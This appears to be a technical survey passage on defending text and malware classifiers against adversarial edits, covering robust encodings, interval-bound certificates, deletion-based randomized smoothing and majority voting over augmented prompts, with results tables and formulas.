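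Spelling correction maps many more variants to the same string. A simple corrector replaces an unknown word with the dictionary word at the smallest edit distance, which turns "natuee" back into "nature". The word recogniser of Pruthi and colleagues corrects typos with a neural network. Both methods can pick the wrong word when a typo has several possible sources. For example, "aut" is one edit from "at", "aunt" and "out". An attacker can search for typos that these methods correct to the wrong word.

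### One code for many spellings

Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, gave words with similar spellings the same code instead of trying to recover the intended word. A BERT classifier receives only the codes. They allowed the attacker to edit every word once by adding, dropping or replacing a letter or swapping two neighbouring letters, with the first and last letters fixed. Even "the movie was miserable" then has 431,842,320 variants, and the average film-review sentence has about $10^{97}$.

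The program builds and uses the codes as follows.

1. Take the 100,000 most frequent words from a large English collection.
2. Link two words if some string is an allowed variant of both. "At" and "aunt" get a link because both can become "aut".
3. Group linked words into clusters, and use the most frequent word in each cluster as its code.
4. Replace every word of an input with its code. A string outside the list gets the code of the most frequent word it could be a typo of, or a mask token if there is no such word.

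The simplest grouping puts words in the same cluster if a chain of links connects them. A listed word and all its typos then share one code. But chains also join words that no typo could confuse, such as "at" and "about", which are connected through other words. The classifier can then no longer tell them apart.

Jones and colleagues therefore also tried a grouping that balances two quantities. Stability is high when the typos of a word lead to few codes, and fidelity is high when common words keep codes of their own. Let $\rho(w)$ be the frequency of word $w$ and $b(w)$ the number of codes that its variants can get. Let $v_w$ be a vector with a 1 in the word's own position and zeros elsewhere, and $\bar v_w$ the frequency-weighted average of these vectors over its cluster. The program tries to maximise

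$$\Phi = -(1-\gamma)\sum_w \rho(w)\,b(w) \;-\; \gamma \sum_w \rho(w)\,\lVert v_w - \bar v_w\rVert^2 .$$

The clustering algorithm starts with every word in its own cluster, repeatedly merges the pair of clusters that raises $\Phi$ most, and stops when no merge raises it. With $\gamma = 0$ only stability counts, and with $\gamma = 1$ every word stays separate. The best value of $\gamma$ on a development set of film reviews was 0.3.

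When two single words with frequencies $a$ and $b$ merge, the second sum rises by $2ab/(a+b)$. Suppose that in 10,000 words of text "at" appears 50 times, "about" 20 times and "abet" 0.01 times. Merging "at" with "about" adds 28.6 to the sum, while merging it with "abet" adds 0.02. The program therefore tends to give up distinctions involving rare words, which the classifier will seldom need.

The table shows average accuracy over six tasks, including film reviews and several tasks on pairs of sentences.

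| BERT with | Clean | After a search | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 86.2% | 6.6% | unknown |
| Data augmentation | 83.1% | 12.2% | unknown |
| Word recogniser | 78.2% | 35.3% | unknown |
| Codes from chains of links | 72.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| Codes from the balanced grouping | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

The last column is exact because the codes leave so few inputs to check. For 66% of the film-review sentences, all the variants produce the same sequence of codes. Most other sentences produce fewer than nine sequences, and the program can run BERT on each. An exhaustive check is impossible without codes, so Jones and colleagues attacked the first three systems with a beam search that tried only a few variants of each word. The true worst-case accuracy of those three systems is probably much lower than the search results.

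Jones and colleagues left adversarial training out of the comparison because searches over single typos had added little to plain augmentation in earlier work, and because methods that shift token vectors cannot handle a typo that changes the number of tokens. The film reviews allow a rough comparison with Pruthi and colleagues, whose adversarially trained BERT reached 47.0% and whose word recogniser reached 75.0% against a single edit in the whole sentence. The balanced codes reached 80.7% with an edit allowed in every word.

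However, the codes lower accuracy on clean inputs by ten points. BERT without a defence is more accurate overall until an attacker alters about 13% of the inputs. Codes therefore suit a filter under steady attack better than one that handles mostly unaltered mail. The loss also depends on the kind of variation. When the attacker could only reorder the inner letters of each word, codes designed for that attack gave a worst-case accuracy of 81.4%.

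### Proofs for word substitutions

Codes work badly for synonyms. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, considered merging all words connected by a chain of similar words, but this would have put 19,122 of their 50,000 words into one class, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Instead, they gave each word its own list of up to eight similar words and let the attacker replace any number of words in a text with words from their lists, which gives a typical film review $10^{31}$ variants.

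They trained classifiers for which a program could prove that none of these variants changes the prediction. Such a proof is called a certificate, and certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate. Worst-case accuracy is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy after an attack.

The proof uses interval bounds. For every number in a word's vector, the program finds the smallest and largest value among the allowed words. It then computes limits for each layer from those of the layer before. Suppose one word contributes a value $a$ between 0.4 and 0.9, another a value $b$ between −0.2 and 0.1, and the classifier labels a review favourable if $2a+3b$ is positive. The lowest possible score is $2(0.4)+3(-0.2)=0.2$, which proves, without testing any combination of replacements, that none can change the label.

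The limits can be much too wide. If a network computes $a-a$, the answer is always 0, but treating the two terms separately gives a range from −0.5 to 0.5. These errors accumulate from layer to layer. Jia and colleagues therefore trained the network to keep its limits narrow, by minimising

$$(1-\kappa)\,\ell + \kappa\,u,$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary loss, $u$ is the upper limit on the loss over all allowed variants, and $\kappa$ sets the balance. Adversarial training pursues a similar goal, but its search can underestimate the worst loss. Interval bounds can only overestimate it.

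The table shows the results for film reviews with a small convolutional network, which combines the vectors of neighbouring words.

| Training | After a genetic search | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Four random copies of each review | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The worst-case accuracy of the network trained with interval bounds is between 74.2% and 75.0%, while that of the augmented network could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%. Augmentation came much closer on a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. The attacker could change only one short sentence in that task, and random copies evidently work better when there are fewer words to combine. The best augmented model scored 70.8% after the search, and the best model trained with interval bounds scored 75.0%.

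Training with interval bounds took two to four times as long per pass and lowered clean accuracy on film reviews from 89% to 81%. After training, certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic search took over three hours.

The method has not worked well on larger networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the limits widen exponentially with the number of layers, which made them too wide to use with BERT. The paper's own method certified 76.45% of film reviews, 7.2 percentage points more than the next best method in its comparison.

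### Random deletion and a majority vote

Randomized smoothing classifies a string by making many randomly altered copies, running an ordinary classifier on each, and returning the most common label. If two strings have nearly the same random copies, they must get nearly the same votes. This is true whichever classifier is used, so the method does not require analysing the inside of the network.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, applied this to Windows programs, which a network classified as malicious or harmless from their raw bytes. To make each copy, they deleted each byte independently with probability $p$. At $p = 0.995$, a file of 250,000 bytes shrinks to about 1,250. A network trained on whole files generally does poorly on such fragments, so they trained theirs on copies with bytes randomly deleted, keeping the original labels. This is data augmentation without the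 originals, and the size of the guarantee depends on how well this training works.

The guarantee depends on the bytes that two similar files share. Suppose an attacker replaces $r$ bytes of a file $x$ to make $x'$. The unchanged bytes form a common subsequence of both files. With probability $p^r$, a random copy of $x$ loses all $r$ bytes that the attacker replaced. Making the same deletions in $x'$ produces an identical copy, which gets the same vote. For example, deleting the third character turns both "free" and "fr3e" into "fre".

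Only the remaining copies, with total probability $1-p^r$, can vote differently. Let $m$ be the share of the vote for the winning label on $x$. At worst, every copy that can switch away from this label does so, which leaves a share of at least $m - (1-p^r)$ on $x'$. The label stays the same as long as this is no less than the threshold $v$:

$$m - 1 + p^r \ge v \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r^* = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1+v-m)}{\log p} \right\rfloor .$$

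The whole number $r^*$ is the certified radius. The proof is longer for insertions and deletions, but replacements are the worst case, so the formula holds for any mixture of $r^*$ edits.

Huang and colleagues let the developer subtract a handicap $\eta$ from each label's share of the vote. With two labels, the threshold for label $y$ against the other label $y'$ is $v = (1+\eta_y-\eta_{y'})/2$, so it equals 0.5 when both handicaps are zero. If 98% of the copies vote for the winning label, then

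$$p=0.995:\ \left\lfloor\frac{\log 0.52}{\log 0.995}\right\rfloor = \lfloor 130.5\rfloor = 130, \qquad p=0.9:\ \left\lfloor\frac{\log 0.52}{\log 0.9}\right\rfloor = \lfloor 6.2\rfloor = 6 .$$

A unanimous vote would raise these radii only to 138 and 6. A large radius therefore requires a high deletion rate, which leaves the classifier with little of the input to use.

Nobody can run the classifier on every possible copy, so the program estimates the vote. It uses 1,000 copies to choose the label and 4,000 more to find a lower limit for $m$ that is correct with 95% probability, so the certificate also holds with 95% probability. Trying every variant within 128 edits to get a proof would take more than $10^{308}$ runs.

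| Deletion rate | Clean accuracy | Median certified radius, in bytes |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 98.9% | none |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 |

With 99.5% deletion, the smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 91% at a radius of 128 bytes. A file reaches that radius only if the base classifier correctly labels at least 97.4% of the copies made by randomly deleting bytes. This threshold is high, but augmentation works best on such random copies. Smoothing turns accuracy under random deletion into a guarantee against deliberately chosen edits.

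The results were worse on a second collection of files, where 99% deletion lowered clean accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9% and gave a median radius of 68. The method is also slow. Certifying a file at 95% deletion took about 17 seconds with an unoptimised program, compared with 0.02 seconds for an ordinary prediction.

An edit of 128 bytes is large for some attacks but small for others. Huang and colleagues ran a widely used set of hand-written detection rules and found that in 83% of matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule, so an attacker could evade most of these rules with fewer than 128 edits. But 137 bytes is only about 0.06% of a typical file, and some attacks change millions of bytes. The team tried six published attacks without limiting the number of edits, and four of them usually exceeded the certified radius. Smoothing still gave the lowest attack success rate against four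 of the six, though this protection is not proven.

A developer who mainly wants to avoid missing malware can set the handicaps so that a small share of the votes is enough to label a file malicious. This raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes at the same accuracy. The radii for harmless files shrink as a result, but attackers have little reason to make those files look malicious.

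### Why short texts tolerate less deletion

By the formula, a string gets a radius of at least 1 only if the program deletes more than half of it on average. A long file can still be classified after losing that much because it contains many clues. But in a 20-word review that depends on the word "riveting", 90% deletion removes that word from nine copies in ten, and the classifier has to guess on most of them. At 95% deletion, a 38-word news item keeps two words on average, and 14% of its copies are empty.

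Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) tested this on text in *CERT-ED*, using RoBERTa and deleting whole words. For each dataset, they highlighted the best of three deletion rates.

| Collection | Average words | Deletion rate | Clean accuracy, before → after | Median radius, in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 38 | 80% | 94.8% → 93.3% | 2 |
| Film reviews | 231 | 90% | 93.5% → 88.3% | 2 |
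| Spam | 228 | 90% | 98.0% → 97.8% | 6 |
| Satirical news | 385 | 95% | 94.2% → 92.1% | 8 |

The film reviews are as long as the spam messages but lost more accuracy and got a smaller radius, probably because they contain fewer clues. A radius of 2 at this deletion rate means the classifier gave the same label to only about 70% to 77% of the copies.

Mail varies in length, so one deletion rate cannot suit every message. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, let the rate grow with the number of words $n$:

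$$p(n) = \max\left(p_{\min},\; 1-\frac{k}{n}\right).$$

A long message then keeps about $k$ words whatever its length. With $k = 23$, the program deletes 97.7% of a 1,000-word email and 90% of a 230-word one. The proof becomes harder because an attacker who adds words also changes the deletion rate. A second version, AdaptDel+, uses the training data to choose how many words to keep for each range of lengths. The table gives clean accuracy and the mean radius in words, counting the radius of every misclassified text as zero.

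| Collection | Fixed 90% | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 97.8%, 5.03 | 97.7%, 6.25 | 96.9%, 12.35 |
| Unreliable news | 98.2%, 4.94 | 97.9%, 5.65 | 95.1%, 10.69 |
| Film reviews | 88.3%, 2.35 | 88.0%, 2.86 | 88.1%, 2.77 |
| Yelp ratings, one to five stars | 58.6%, 0.75 | 57.0%, 0.99 | 56.2%, 0.77 |

Huang and colleagues describe the gain as up to 30 orders of magnitude in the number of variants covered. Each additional word of radius multiplies that number by many thousands, and on spam the improvement amounts to only about seven words. Much of the improvement comes from deleting more. When they raised AdaptDel's minimum deletion rate from 90% to 95%, the mean radius on spam rose to 11.58 with a clean accuracy of 97.7%, nearly matching AdaptDel+. On Yelp ratings, where RoBERTa without smoothing scored 69.3%, all three methods lowered accuracy by more than ten points and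 protected against at most one changed word.

### Voting without a proof

A developer can also take a majority vote over the model's answers to copies that are much closer to the original. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs*, asked Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku several versions of each question and returned the most common answer. They used 400 questions from each of six collections, one of which asks whether a film review is favourable. With up to six versions, average accuracy rose by 1.8 percentage points over a single answer for paraphrases and by 1.2 points for random typos. Repeating the identical question raised it by 0.9 points, so variation contributed about half of the gain from paraphrases and little of the gain from typos.

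Stronger models had less room to improve. On multilingual questions, voting over copies with typos lowered the accuracy of Claude 4.5 Opus from 88.25% to 87.00%, a difference of only five questions.

Kozodoi and colleagues measured accuracy on unaltered questions, so their results do not show whether voting helps against variants. Voting in this form would not give a certificate. Their typo generator altered about one word in 20, so it would leave an attacker's edit untouched in most copies. Copies of the original and attacked texts would then seldom match, but the argument from common subsequences works only if they match more than half the time. Six votes are also too few, because even if all six agree, the 95% lower limit on the share of the vote is only 61%.

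### Changes outside the guarantees

Every guarantee covers a precisely defined set of changes, and an attacker is free to make others.

| Method | Changes covered | Examples of changes not covered |
|---|---|---|
| NFKC | Different encodings and styles of the same character | Typos, "V1agra" |
| Robust Encodings | One edit inside each word | New first letters, a space within a word |
| Interval bounds | Replacements from fixed lists of similar words | Typos, added or missing words |
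| RS-Del | Any edits to about 130 bytes | A large block of harmless code |
| CERT-ED and AdaptDel | Any edits to a few words | One typo in each of 30 words |

The word-level certificates and Robust Encodings complement each other. CERT-ED counts a completely rewritten word as one edit, so it covers "V1agra" and a short polite ending, but a typo in every word soon exceeds its radius. Robust Encodings covers a typo in every word, but not even one added word. Neither guarantee covers an attack like Lowd and Meek's, which adds 30 words typical of legitimate mail to a spam message.

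A certificate can also cover edits that change the correct label. Huang and colleagues point out in *RS-Del* that "He likes cat" and "He hates cat" differ by one word, so a sentiment classifier with a certified radius of 1 word must give one of them the wrong label. Interval bounds largely avoid this problem because people choose the list of similar words based on meaning. For edit distance, a larger radius is better only if the edits within it preserve the correct label.
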